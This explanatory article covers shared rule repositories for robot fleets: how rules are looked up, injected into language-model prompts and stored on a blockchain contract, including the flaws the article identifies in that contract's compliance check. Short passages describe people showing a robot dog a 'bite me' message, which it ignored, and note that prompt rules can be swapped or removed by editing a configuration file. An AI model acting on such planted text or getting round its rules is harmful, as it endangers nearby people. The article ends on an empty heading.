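# Shared cloud rule repositories for robots: how rules are looked up, generated and controlled

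## What is a shared rule repository for robots?

A shared rule repository is a central store of behavioural rules that many robots query over a network. A behavioural rule specifies what a robot must, may or must not do under a given condition, for example "do not enter a lift that already holds a patient on a bed". The robots that use the same repository make up a fleet. When one of them meets a situation that no stored rule covers, a person or a program writes a new rule, and the whole fleet receives it after a check. Shared rule repositories are part of cloud robotics, the branch of robotics in which robots use remote computers and shared data as well as their onboard computers and data.

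A shared repository lets engineers fix a gap in the rules once for every robot. People write a hospital robot's rules before it starts work, and situations then come up that the rules don't cover. If engineers correct each robot separately, they have to make the same fix hundreds of times, or more likely they fix some robots and miss others. The drawback of sharing rules is that a bad rule also reaches every robot.

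### The loop, with an example

A delivery robot carrying medicines along a hospital corridor encounters a hissing oxygen cylinder on the floor. The repository has rules about spills, beds, closed doors and people on crutches, but none about gas cylinders.

The robot first draws up a situation description, which summarizes the place, objects, people and task. For example, it might list a hospital corridor, a cylinder on the floor, a hissing sound, two people nearby and a delivery under way. A robot that does not process sound would report the cylinder but not the hiss, so every later step would deal with a milder situation than the real one.

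The robot then sends the description as a query, and the repository returns any stored rules whose conditions fit. The robot applies a fitting rule either in its planning or through a guard, which is a program outside the robot's planning model that checks an action and can block it. Sometimes the search returns a false match, which is a rule that does not fit the situation. For example, a rule for pushing light obstacles to the side of the corridor would match "object on the floor" and send the robot straight at the leaking cylinder. If the search returns nothing, the robot reports a missing rule and falls back on its default behaviour, usually stopping, which it also does when it cannot reach the repository.

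The report of a missing rule starts the second half of the loop. A person or a program writes a candidate rule, a new rule that nobody has yet approved for other robots. For the corridor it might read: "If a gas cylinder is lying on the floor or hissing, do not touch it or drive past it; stop at a distance, warn people nearby and call staff." A check ought to catch a fault in this wording. Oxygen equipment can hiss in normal use, so the word "or" would halt robots beside patients whose supply is working properly. Once someone has corrected the wording, the rule owner, the person or body with the technical power to change the repository, publishes the rule so that the next robot to meet a fallen, hissing cylinder can find it. A careful owner would use a staged release, giving the rule to a few robots first and to the rest only if no fault appears.

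### Facts, skills and rules

So far, robots have mostly shared facts and skills rather than behavioural rules, which determine what a robot is allowed to do. Facts, such as a map of the corridor or a three-dimensional model of an oxygen cylinder, describe the world. Skills are ways of doing something. *ElasticROS* (2022), a paper on dividing a robot's computing between the robot and remote machines, gives the example of one robot's method for opening a pillbox, which could be passed to other robots, even different models, without reprogramming.

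For example, a robot could download an accurate model of the cylinder, with its weight and grasp points, and a well-tested skill for lifting heavy objects. Both downloads would be correct, but together they would make the robot more likely to pick up a leaking cylinder.

The word "rule" can be confusing because robotics papers often use it for something else. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (Paulius and Sun, 2018) illustrates logical knowledge with the statement that a room containing a fridge and a stove is a kitchen. Scheutz's *Teach One, Teach All* (2014) lists rules alongside dictionaries, skills and maps as things that robots could share, but its later example is a "production rule", an if-then step that a reasoning system uses to draw conclusions. Rules of this sort are used to infer new facts, not to forbid actions. In Scheutz's own demonstration, the two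 robots shared a newly taught skill rather than a rule.

Some behavioural rules can be shared between robots with different bodies. Markus Waibel, one of the researchers on the RoboEarth project described below, wrote in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013) that raw movement data and motor settings are often too specific to one machine to be useful to another, whereas maps, object models and descriptions of how doors swing had transferred successfully. "Do not touch the cylinder" should transfer at least as well, since it applies to robots on wheels and on legs. Rules with numbers in them are harder to share because the right number can depend on the robot. For example, a safe speed near a bed depends on the robot's weight and how fast it brakes.

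### RoboEarth and its relatives

James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, according to Rapyuta Robotics' *Cloud Robotics* (2020). He proposed that robots hand heavy computation to data centres and build up a shared database of skills and knowledge about the world. A European project called RoboEarth was already working on such a database by then.

*A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) described what RoboEarth stored: object models, maps and "action recipes". A recipe lists the steps of a task, their order and the objects involved, in terms that do not depend on a particular machine. The recipe for serving a drink includes driving to the bottle, grasping it and handing it over at the bed. Each robot translates the steps into its own movements. In one test, two types of football-playing robot took turns in a maze of 48 squares, and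 each uploaded a table of how useful every move had proved, until all of them took the shortest path. In another, a robot that started with no information about the room, the objects or the task downloaded the drink recipe and served a drink in a mock-up hospital room. In a third, a precise robot arm learned how a cupboard door swings, and a less precise robot used the downloaded result to open the door. CORDIS's *A new World Wide Web strictly for robots*, an interview on the European Commission's research site, reports six demonstrations. In the best known, four robots shared information through the cloud while caring for patients in a simulated hospital.

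Before a robot used a recipe, RoboEarth checked whether the robot was able to carry it out. *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments* (Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, 2013) describes how a program compares the components the recipe requires with the robot's description of its own parts and software. This check resembles a permission, but it establishes only whether the robot can do the task, not whether it may. A robot with a strong enough gripper would pass the check for lifting the oxygen cylinder even if it was not allowed to lift it.

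RoboEarth at first offered only storage. Robohub's *Rapyuta the RoboEarth Cloud Engine* recounts how the project's cloud engine, Rapyuta, added computing so that a robot could run demanding programs in a data centre. Waibel told CORDIS that this suits tasks without hard real-time requirements, and the same limit applies to looking up rules. A robot can wait a second for a rule about a cylinder at the far end of a corridor, but not for permission to brake. Members of the team later founded Rapyuta Robotics, whose developers judged the original code impractical to build on and began a new version.

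KnowRob, the reasoning software behind RoboEarth's database, covered how a robot should act in more detail. *KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers queries during a task, such as where to stand, how to hold a cup and how much force to apply. Robots using KnowRob have made pizza, set tables and carried out chemical experiments. Some of the stored knowledge relates to conduct, such as keeping a cup upright so it doesn't spill, but its purpose is to get the task done well.

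RoboBrain, a project at Cornell and Stanford, came nearer to rules than the others. In *RoboBrain*, Saxena, Jain and colleagues (2014) reported a network of 44,347 concepts joined by 98,465 relations, drawn from research groups and internet sources such as Wikipedia. Each entry carried a probability that it was correct, and people could approve or disapprove of entries through a web page. Some of the knowledge they describe reads almost like behavioural rules: keep an opened bottle upright, move eggs slowly and close to the table, keep a knife away from people. Researchers commonly express such preferences as cost functions, formulas that score possible movements so that the robot can pick the best. A cost function does not forbid any movement, so if every available path passes near a person, a robot carrying a knife takes the least bad one, whereas a rule against carrying knives near people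 would stop it from moving.

Sharing helped in these experiments, but not on every measure. When a robot used RoboBrain to choose between two programs for turning spoken-style instructions into actions, it scored 34.2 out of 100 on one measure, against 31.7 and 23.7 for the programs alone. On a second measure, one of the programs scored 27.0 alone, against 24.2 when the robot used RoboBrain.

Two early designs contain most of the loop, but they store recipes and facts instead of rules. Waibel and colleagues imagine a robot that finds a hospital door closed and asks for help. An operator opens the door by steering the robot's arm with a joystick and stores the result as a recipe, which a second robot later uses on a kitchen door. Tenorth, Kamei and colleagues built a similar system in a mock-up convenience store (*Building Knowledge-enabled Cloud Robotics Applications using the Ubiquitous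 Network Robot Platform*, 2013). When a customer asked where to find a product and the query returned nothing, the robot paused and sent a request to a human operator, who added the location to the shared store, and the robot then tried again. A wrong location would have sent a customer to the wrong shelf, but a wrong rule about a gas cylinder is more serious, so a rule repository needs a check on operators' edits before they reach the fleet.

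Researchers in this field seem to have considered rules important, but they had more pressing problems. Waibel and colleagues expected a global network of robots to raise legal, moral, privacy and safety risks, but judged that these were "dwarfed" for the time being by the technical difficulties. Simple sharing of facts was already in commercial use. They cite Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, which ran about 1,000 machines on a common model of their surroundings.

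### Why rules can now be sentences

All of these systems except RoboBrain relied on formal languages. To store a rule about the cylinder in RoboEarth, an engineer would have had to define "gas cylinder", "leaking" and "keep away from" in the project's fixed vocabulary, which had about 130 classes of action in 2013, and then write software to act on them. A hospital safety officer could not have done this, and an engineer would have had to repeat it for every situation outside the vocabulary.

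Language models changed this. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. The text it works from is called the prompt. When a language model steers a robot, the prompt typically contains the task, a description of the surroundings and the robot's available actions, and the model replies with the steps to take. A rule can go into the same prompt as a plain sentence, without anyone first having to define a word like "hissing".

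Early on, the models had no connection to the physical world and could propose steps that a robot could not carry out. *RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025) describes how Ahn and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by tying the model to a set of skills that the robot had already learned, so that the robot becomes the model's "hands and eyes". For their own remedy, Bozcuoğlu and Liu trained a fairly small language model on 350 reviewed action recipes, gave it an up-to-date description of a simulated home, and had it write new recipes in RoboEarth's format on request. The program adds each recipe to the shared knowledge network, where the robot's control software looks up the steps one by one and aborts if the robot lacks a needed capability.

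One request was "Serve me the red small fruit". RoboEarth's vocabulary has no entry for the colour or size of fruit, but the model still chose the strawberry. A rule repository needs this flexibility because the people who write rules and the robots that describe situations will rarely use the same words. The model was not reliable, though. Out of 100 attempts at each request, it produced 76 usable recipes for the fruit, 88 for serving a drink, 97 for looking at the objects on a table and 73 for clearing the table.

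"Usable" here means well-formed. A recipe fails if it names an object that is not in the home or a term that is not in the vocabulary, and the system then asks the model again. The system does not check whether the plan is a good idea. In the recipe for "Clean the dining table" that Bozcuoğlu and Liu present as a working example, the robot picks up every object on the table and puts it in the trash. Every object exists and every step is possible, but the robot has no rule about what it may throw away.

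RecipeMasterLLM therefore automates the writing of shared entries for skills, in simulation. None of the systems from RoboEarth to RecipeMasterLLM stores permissions and prohibitions as separate entries, tests a proposed rule for safety or releases one to a fleet in stages. Other projects do start from rules. For example, the company OpenMind has a scheme for keeping robots' rules on a blockchain, and other research covers constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that steer or judge an AI model's behaviour. These projects cover separate parts of the loop, but they all first need a way to find the right rule in the repository from a robot's description of a corridor.

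## How does a robot find the rule that fits its situation?

To look up a rule, a robot senses its surroundings, turns the readings into a description of its situation, compares that description with the conditions of the stored rules, ranks the rules that match, and settles any conflict between them.

How hard it is for a robot to find the right rule depends on what the rules are about. When a rule applies to a place, the robot only has to compare coordinates, which is how drones already look up rules. For a rule about a kind of situation, such as a leaking cylinder, the robot has to compare meanings, which is harder.

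### Rules for places: drones and roads

European Union countries restrict drone flights in geographical zones, for example around airports. Article 15 of the EU's drone regulation requires a country that defines such zones to publish them, with their periods of validity, "in a common unique digital format".

A program searches for the rule using the drone's position, its height and the time. It tests whether the drone is inside a zone by drawing an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counting how often the line crosses the zone's boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. The program then checks the height against the zone's limits and the time against its period of validity. The result is yes or no, whatever wording the authority used. The measured position may be a few metres out, but the program can allow for this by treating the zone as slightly larger.

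Agreeing on the data format has taken longer. In 2022, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, named ED-269 as the standard format in its notice *Drone guidance extended and updated to support safe drone operations*. That format came from a specification for geofencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of a zone, and it needed changes to handle, for example, airspace whose limits shift during the day. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published the successor, ED-318, in 2024 as *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange*.

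Countries publish their own drone zones, but a common European map is unfinished. EASA's map in the new format contains test data from Ireland and Spain, and the agency warns against using it to plan flights. Ireland's own file, on the Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* page, is labelled "reference only", and pilots must also check temporary restrictions and notices before each flight. Manufacturers nevertheless rely on the national data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*, drones from the Chinese maker DJI with an EU class label have used only official zones since January 2026, by which time DJI had removed its own.

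The European standard for drone geo-awareness, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), published in March 2026, requires a drone to detect a possible breach of a zone and alert the pilot. It leaves geofencing optional, so the drone does not have to stop. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), released in February 2026, the European Commission promised faster digital publication of zones, an assessment of geofencing, and a possible extension of these awareness requirements to all drones above 100 grams. For now, the system depends on a person to read the warning and decide what to do, and a delivery robot alone in a corridor may have no one to do this.

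A vehicle needs more than its position to find the road rule that applies, because a speed limit can also depend on the direction of travel, the type of vehicle and the time of day. The ISO 24315 series of standards is meant to provide "trustworthy, authoritative, machine-interpretable" rules for using roads, according to *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), the part of the series that describes how such a system would operate. ISO published the vocabulary in March 2025, covering fixed rules such as ordinary speed limits and changing ones such as traffic signals. The operating concept and architecture followed in October 2025, but the detailed requirements were still a draft in the approval phase in mid-2026. In that draft, ISO divides the work among four systems: one for the regulations, one for distributing them, one for those who use them, and one for handling discrepancies. A hospital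 would also need a system for handling discrepancies, because a notice on a ward door will eventually contradict the stored rule.

England already runs a central store of this kind. *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), a British government page, explains that traffic authorities publish speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets to the store, and anyone can query it for free. Causeway, a software company whose predecessor helped to start the scheme, reports around 130,000 orders from 200 authorities and over 250 users of the data. Publishing is still voluntary. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to make it compulsory, but the necessary regulation had not yet gone before Parliament at the end of September 2026, according to *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a page by the software supplier AppyWay.

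A digital entry in the English store is only an extract from the legal order, so a vehicle that follows a faulty entry can still break the law. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* also warns that the data format covers most orders but not all, and that some older ones do not fit it well. If a fixed format leaves out some parking restrictions, one for hospitals will leave out much more of what can happen there.

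### Describing a corridor

Coordinates are still useful indoors. A hospital can use them to mark a zone around its scanner room and keep robots out. But a cylinder can fall over anywhere, so a rule about fallen cylinders has to refer to the cylinder rather than a location.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule lookup for a robot in a simulated home. The system describes the robot's situation as a graph, which lists objects and the relations between them. Each object has fixed tags, such as "flammable" or "heat source", and states that can change. The system uses eight states (cooked, dusty, frozen, hot, open, stained, switched on and wet) and three relations (inside, on top of and next to). A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, fills in the graph from the robot's cameras.

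After each action, the model updates only the part of the graph around the objects the robot has just handled or is about to handle. The rest stays unchanged, so a running tap remains in the graph after the robot has turned away. In a test where the model rebuilt the whole graph at every step, the robot completed 40.0% of tasks safely, down from 48.7%. Hazards outside the current view dropped out of the graph, and the model made more mistakes because it had more to describe each time.

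The oxygen cylinder example shows how much a short vocabulary leaves out. A cylinder would be "on top of" the floor whether it was lying down or standing up. None of the eight states means "leaking", and the model works from images, so it can't detect the hiss. Sima and colleagues point out that engineers can add states and tags, and claim only that the present ones are sufficient for the rules they tested. A hospital would have to add its own, and anticipate the need for "leaking" before a cylinder leaked.

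### Exact conditions and text similarity

The older way to match a description to a rule is to write the rule's conditions in a formal language and test whether each one holds. The description and the rule need not use the same words, because the vocabulary can record that one thing is a kind of another. In the convenience-store system described earlier, Tenorth and colleagues let customers ask the price of a general category such as green tea, and the program gave the range of prices for all products listed under it. Similarly, a rule about gas cylinders would apply to oxygen cylinders if the vocabulary listed them as a type of gas cylinder.

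With exact conditions, the corridor robot finds the right rule as long as it recognizes the cylinder. If its vision software labels the object "metal container", the cylinder rule does not match and the robot reports a missing rule. False matches still happen when a condition is as broad as "object on the floor".

Text similarity copes better with differences in wording. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space:

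score(s, r) = (s · r) / (‖s‖ ‖r‖)

Here s is the list of numbers for the situation description, and r is the list for the rule. The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for "something is blocking a corridor" and one for "dangerous gas". The robot's description covers the corridor, the floor, two people and a delivery, but mentions the hiss in only one phrase, so its list might be (0.9, 0.3). The list for a rule about fallen boxes, "if a box has fallen in a corridor, push it to the wall so that beds can pass", might be (1, 0), and the list for the gas cylinder rule might be (0.3, 1). The box rule then scores 0.95 and the cylinder rule 0.58. Real lists are much longer and their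 numbers don't have such clear labels, but Sima and colleagues think text similarity did poorly in their tests because of the same effect. When a description covers a whole scene, the irrelevant detail dilutes the signs of a hazard in one corner.

The text search also returned the two highest-scoring rules at every step, however low their scores were. A search like this can't detect that a rule is missing unless its designers set a minimum score.

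### Rules written over tags

Sima and colleagues' own method uses exact conditions that refer to tags instead of particular objects. One rule prohibits leaving anything flammable next to a heat source. It covers oil by a stove and would also cover a paper towel by a toaster, even without a specific rule about paper towels.

Each rule specifies its type, a dangerous state, and a test of whether the robot has removed the danger. A temporal rule concerns a state that the robot has to correct before it finishes the task. A situational rule concerns an action that would be dangerous in the current state, so it also specifies that action. In the rule about clean plates, for example, the state is a dusty or stained surface and the action is putting food on it. The robot passes the test if the surface is clean before the food touches it. The rule applies only when the robot is about to put food on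 the surface, so at each step the robot's planner names both the action to take now and the one it expects to take next.

The rules began as 20 safety principles in ordinary language. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, translated the words of each principle into tags, picked out the actions that would turn a harmless state into a dangerous one, and wrote the test. Two rounds of automatic processing and about an hour of checking by a person produced 14 situational rules and 6 temporal ones. The rules are designed so that only the action part needs rewriting for a robot with different abilities, which would suit a repository that serves several kinds of robot. The study used one simulated robot at a time and no shared repository.

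It is easy to overlook that a rule about keeping "flammable" objects away from heat sources would not cover the oxygen cylinder. Oxygen makes other things burn faster but does not itself burn, so a program that tags objects correctly would not tag the cylinder "flammable". The hospital needs a tag such as "compressed gas", which would let a single rule cover oxygen, nitrous oxide and any other gas it buys in cylinders.

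The cylinder rule from the hospital example would also have to be split. "Do not touch it or drive past it" is situational and would apply when the robot is about to do either. "Call staff" is temporal, because the robot has to do it at some point. But this system only requires temporal rules to be met by the end of the task, so a robot could deliver its medicines before reporting the leak and still pass the test.

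### How well the tags worked

Sima and colleagues tested the system on IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks with 388 latent risks, such as a dirty plate or a stove left on. They left out 11 tasks that the simulator could not display reliably. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small vision-language model that planned the robot's actions. A task counts as safe if the robot completed it and dealt with every risk that arose.

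| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed safely (%) | Risks dealt with before a risky action (%) | Risks dealt with after an action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 69.3 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| Planner with general safety tips and step-by-step reasoning | 57.6 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 61.1 |
| Full system, with text similarity instead of tags | 62.0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| Full system, with only the bare rules as guidance | 71.3 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
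| Full system | 71.3 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 89.4 |

With tag matching, 73 of 150 tasks were safe, compared with 36 with text similarity. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the tags, because the text search used a description of the whole scene, took no account of what the robot was about to do, and always returned two rules. A text search that described only the objects the robot was about to handle, and rejected low-scoring matches, might have done considerably better.

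Larger models also completed more tasks safely. With GPT-4o as the planner, the safe completion rate rose from 35.3% to 66.2%. About a third of the tasks still ended in failure or with a risk left unattended, even though the simulator gave the system a correct list of the objects in each home, which a hospital robot would not have. The researchers also used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to write the descriptions, because the small one tended to report things that were not there.

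At least one of the 20 rules could apply to about 80% of the 388 risks, and the other 80 or so had no rule. The 80% figure doesn't measure whether the robot noticed the danger or responded correctly. The rules and vocabulary were also made to fit each other and tried on one benchmark, so the figure is not an estimate of what share of a hospital's risks 20 rules would cover.

The robot also needed guidance on how to apply the rules it found. Given only the rules, the planner completed 28.1% of tasks safely. The full system added short instructions on how and when to follow each rule, with one example that had worked, and revised the instructions after successes and failures. In a separate test on 90 tasks, safe completion rose from 20.0% with the initial instructions to 42.2% after the robot had practised on 60 other tasks. In an early version of the instructions for open storage, the robot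 was instructed to close the door as soon as possible. When asked to fetch a peach, it opened and closed the fridge twice without taking the peach out. The instructions were then revised so that the robot would close the door after the last item.

### False matches and missing rules

If the corridor robot stops because it finds no rule for the cylinder, the delivery is late and somebody comes to look. But if the search returns the rule for fallen boxes, the robot pushes a leaking cylinder towards the wall. This may damage the valve, and the robot stays close to the leak instead of keeping its distance and calling staff.

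A false match is also harder to discover than a missing rule. A robot reports a missing rule, but after a false match it logs that it found and followed a rule, so nobody learns of the gap until there is an accident. The next robot to send a similar description will probably get the same wrong rule.

A false match with a cautious rule, such as one for wet floors, only slows the robot down. A missing rule is safer than a false match only if the robot stops by default. In Sima and colleagues' system, the robot carries on with its plan when no rule matches. This prevents needless halts in a kitchen but leaves the robot unprotected against risks that the rules do not cover.

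### When several rules match

Text similarity ranks rules by how closely their wording matches the description, not by how much harm would follow from ignoring them. Exact conditions and tags return every rule whose conditions hold, without ranking them. Often the robot can obey all of these rules by choosing an action that every one of them permits.

Suppose the robot is standing in a fire doorway when it detects the leak. One rule prohibits moving closer to the cylinder, and another prohibits stopping in a fire doorway. The robot can satisfy both by backing out. But if a bed is blocking the way behind it, the robot has to break one of the rules. Sima and colleagues describe no method for such conflicts, but engineers can choose from three common ones.

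The rule owner can give each rule a priority, so that, for example, keeping away from gas outranks keeping doorways clear. This always produces an answer if no two rules have the same priority. The priorities become hard to maintain when several departments contribute rules, since each department tends to think its own rules are the most important.

Another method is to prefer the more specific rule. A rule is more specific than another if every situation that meets its conditions also meets the other's. "Gas cylinder on the floor" is more specific than "object on the floor", so the cylinder rule overrides the rule for clearing obstacles, and nobody has to assign priorities. But many pairs of rules cannot be ranked this way. For example, "gas cylinder" and "object in front of a fire door" overlap, but neither includes all of the other. Preferring the more specific rule can also be dangerous.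 If a rule allows robots to move empty cylinders, it overrides the general ban on touching cylinders, and a robot that mistakes a full cylinder for an empty one will pick it up.

Preferring the stricter rule avoids that accident because the ban always takes priority. But this makes exceptions impossible, so robots could never move empty cylinders. It also doesn't resolve the blocked doorway case, where both rules are prohibitions.

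A hospital would probably need to combine these methods. The stricter rule could win by default, and an exception could override a ban only if the exception's author had named the ban and the rule owner had agreed. Priorities would then decide only cases where no permitted action was left. One example is the blocked doorway, where one of the two rules prohibits stopping, the usual default behaviour.

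## How does a retrieved rule change what the robot does?

After a robot retrieves a rule, its software has to apply the rule to the robot's actions. The software can add the rule's text to the prompt of the language model that plans those actions. It can also compile (translate) the rule into a test that a guard program runs on each action before the motors receive it.

The prompt method works for any rule a person can put into words, but the model may not follow it. A guard blocks every action that fails its test, but engineers can write tests for only some rules, and the tests depend on the robot's sensor readings.

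### A robot dog with rules in its prompt

OpenMind, whose blockchain scheme was mentioned earlier, uses the prompt method. Its published rule set is one paragraph based on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure people or stand by while they get hurt. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. OpenMind added requirements to treat humans and other robots with kindness and respect, and to stay at least 50 cm from humans "unless explicitly instructed otherwise".

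*A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the system on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A vision-language model describes the camera's view, and speech recognition software transcribes what people say. Another program joins the two into a short text that begins "You see". The robot's software puts this text and the rules into a prompt for Llama, a language model from Meta. Llama outputs a command such as "forward", "turn left" or "stretch", and the robot performs it.

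In the hospital corridor, the prompt might contain "You see a metal cylinder lying on the floor" along with the rule about gas cylinders. The model would have to infer that the rule applies and choose a command that complies with it.

Rules written in a prompt are very easy to change. Schoolchildren saw at once that they could turn the dog into a cat by replacing one word. But a rule in a prompt only makes some replies more likely than others. Zhong and colleagues write that the rules "strongly influenced" the robot's actions without deterministically controlling them. They usually ran the model at a temperature of 0.9, which makes its replies vary, so the same prompt could produce different commands. A lower temperature would reduce the variation but would not guarantee correct replies.

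In one failure, two parts of the prompt conflicted. The team had told the model to behave like a dog, but had also given it distance readings from a laser scanner so that it would avoid obstacles. The robot turned towards the obstacles instead. When the team asked why it had not avoided a dangerous object 32 cm to its left, the model replied, in character, that it was trying to smell the object. The team solved the problem by adding context to the readings, for example that the nearby object was a human who looked scared. This improved the description in this case, but the model could still ignore a reading.

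More encouragingly, the model often referred to the rules in its output, and Zhong and colleagues report that the robot consistently behaved safely. When people in public places held up a phone showing the words "bite me", the vision model described the message and the robot did not act on it. But the team did not publish counts or repeat the same scenes without the rules. The prompt also told the model to be a dog that is friendly to humans, so the robot might have behaved just as well without the rules.

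Sima and colleagues counted outcomes in the simulated homes described earlier. Adding only the text of the matching rules to the prompt helped the planner, but most tasks still ended in failure or with a risk left unattended.

### Too slow for a distance rule

A language model also takes time to reply. The robot dog combined its sensor descriptions once a second. In the later design described in OpenMind's *Architecture*, a small model for urgent decisions takes about 0.3 seconds to respond and the main model takes about 2 seconds. A third model reviews how the robot is treating people and sends the main model a critique every 30 seconds.

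A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres in the time the main model takes to reply. If a person steps into its path 1 metre away, the robot reaches them before the model replies, even if the model always follows the 50 cm rule.

OpenMind's *Configuration* advises developers to handle collision avoidance in low-level control loops rather than leave it to the language model. These loops are simple, fast programs that run alongside the model. They resemble guards, but developers build them for each robot, and they do not take their limits from the shared rule set. If the owner changed the distance in a shared rule from 50 cm to 1 metre, the prompt would change but the control loop would keep its old distance.

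### Rules in an Ethereum contract

OpenMind stores its rule set on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record that many computers hold in identical copies). The rules are in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract follows ERC-7777, a standard that Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proposed on behalf of OpenMind and others. In December 2025 the proposal had the status "Review" and was not yet final.

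To fetch the rules, the robot's software sends a request to a server connected to Ethereum. The request specifies the contract's address, a function called getRuleSet and a version number. The server returns an encoded string, which the software decodes into text for the prompt.

Robots using OpenMind's system do not describe their situation when they request rules. Every robot receives the same text wherever it is, so the system has no lookup step. This is practical because the whole rule set is only 658 characters long. A hospital with hundreds of rules would have to put them all in every prompt or add a search. It would also pay more to store them, since Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for running contracts. Liphardt and colleagues warn that very large rule sets could become expensive or stop the contract from working, and suggest limiting the number of rules in a set.

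In the standard, a rule set is a list of separate rules, such as "A robot must keep a 1m distance from humans." But the list in OpenMind's published sample response has a single entry, which contains all three laws, the demand for kindness and the 50 cm limit. A robot can therefore agree only to the whole entry, and the contract cannot record that a robot broke the distance rule but kept the others.

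### Who can change the text

OpenMind describes rules on the blockchain as immutable, which is true of each version but not of the rules as a whole. In the sample code that accompanies the proposal on Ethereum's standards site, only the contract's owner can publish a new rule set, and the owner can do so at any time without anyone's consent. The contract gives the new set the next version number and keeps the old versions, and anyone can see what changed.

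A new version doesn't automatically reach the robots. OpenMind's sample request specifies version 2 by number. If a robot's software uses this form, it will keep receiving version 2 after the owner publishes version 3, until someone edits the number. This protects the robot from a bad new version but also delays an urgent correction.

A robot registers with the contract under a particular version, and the sample code accepts any version it holds, including one the owner has replaced. The robot stays on that version until it leaves and registers again. An owner could use this for a staged release, with a few robots registered under version 3 and the rest under version 2.

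Going back to an earlier version is awkward because the sample code rejects any rule set identical to one already stored. An owner who wants to undo version 3 cannot republish version 2 unchanged as version 4. The owner has to either change at least one character or have every robot request version 2 again.

Whoever configures a robot can also bypass the contract. The sample file in OpenMind's guide lists the Ethereum rules as one of the robot's inputs, along with a camera. If someone deletes that line, the robot stops fetching the rules. The blockchain protects the stored text from secret changes, but it doesn't control the robot's configuration file or its model.

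### A compliance check that always passes

ERC-7777 includes a function, checkCompliance, that is supposed to determine whether a robot complies with a rule. Liphardt and colleagues propose to enforce rule sets by requiring robots to join contracts that run this check. For example, a hospital could use such a contract to let only registered robots call a lift.

In the sample code, a function goes through the rules in the robot's registered version one at a time and checks whether the robot has agreed to each. It stops with an error if the robot has not agreed and returns "true" if it has, regardless of what the robot has done since.

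A robot's owner can mark the robot as non-compliant with a rule, and anyone can read the mark through a separate function. But checkCompliance never reads it, even though the comment above that function says "true" means the robot has agreed to the rule "and is compliant". The code also defines an error message for non-compliant robots but never uses it. If a robot agreed to the 50 cm rule and then ran into a patient, it would still pass the check and could still call the lift, even if its owner recorded the violation.

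A programmer could add one line to make checkCompliance read the mark. The mark would still come from the robot's owner, who has a reason to report good behaviour. A contract has no sensors, so its only information about what happened in a corridor is what someone reports. Humans can also register, and the sample code treats them as compliant without checking.

A robot must pass the same check to leave the contract, so it cannot leave if its owner has withdrawn its agreement to a rule. If the robot does pass, the sample code lets anyone trigger its departure.

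The standard also provides for a secret key in a secure chip on the robot. To prove its identity, the robot uses the key to sign a random number, called a challenge. This could prevent one robot from posing as another, but it would not show how either robot behaves. In the sample code, however, the contract's hardware check creates a challenge and reports success without waiting for a signature. The registration function does not run the check.

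The sample code would not run as printed, because it uses several variables it never defines, and the contract that OpenMind put on the blockchain may differ from it. But other developers are likely to start from the sample, and they could easily conclude, wrongly, from the function name checkCompliance that somebody has checked the robot's behaviour.

### Rules on a test network

The contract that OpenMind documents is on Holesky, a test network where developers could try out Ethereum software without spending real money. In September 2025, the Ethereum Foundation's *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025) said that most of the remaining computers running the network would shut down two weeks after a final upgrade, and that application developers should use another test network, Sepolia. A copy of OpenMind's *Asimov Governance* from 25 March 2026 still gave the Holesky address.

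If a fetch fails, OpenMind's function returns "None", a programming value meaning no result. The evidence does not establish that OpenMind's robots have been running without rules since Holesky closed.

One reason is that OpenMind has worked on the fetching software since the announcement. The March 2026 release notes for version 1.0.1 of its robot software, OM1, mention a new address for the server that the rule-fetching program contacts (OpenMind, 2026). The notes do not give the address, which could belong to a server for a different network. The documentation may be out of date.

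Each robot also has local rules, because OpenMind's *Configuration* page requires every configuration file to include a text of the laws that the robot must follow. A robot that cannot reach the blockchain may therefore still have rules in its prompt. OpenMind does not explain there whether the local text replaces the fetched rules after a failure or always accompanies them, which matters if the two texts differ.

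According to OpenMind's *OM1* page as of July 2026, the company had since rewritten OM1 in another programming language and stopped maintaining the old version. The new version still lacked several of the old one's features, and it is unclear whether rule fetching was one of them.

The case shows a weakness in the documented design. OpenMind chose a blockchain so that the rules would last, but put them on a network whose operators had always been free to shut it down. A robot also needs to treat "None" as a fault. If the software just leaves the rules out of the prompt, the language model keeps planning as usual, and its replies may not show that the rules are missing.

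### Turning a rule into a guard

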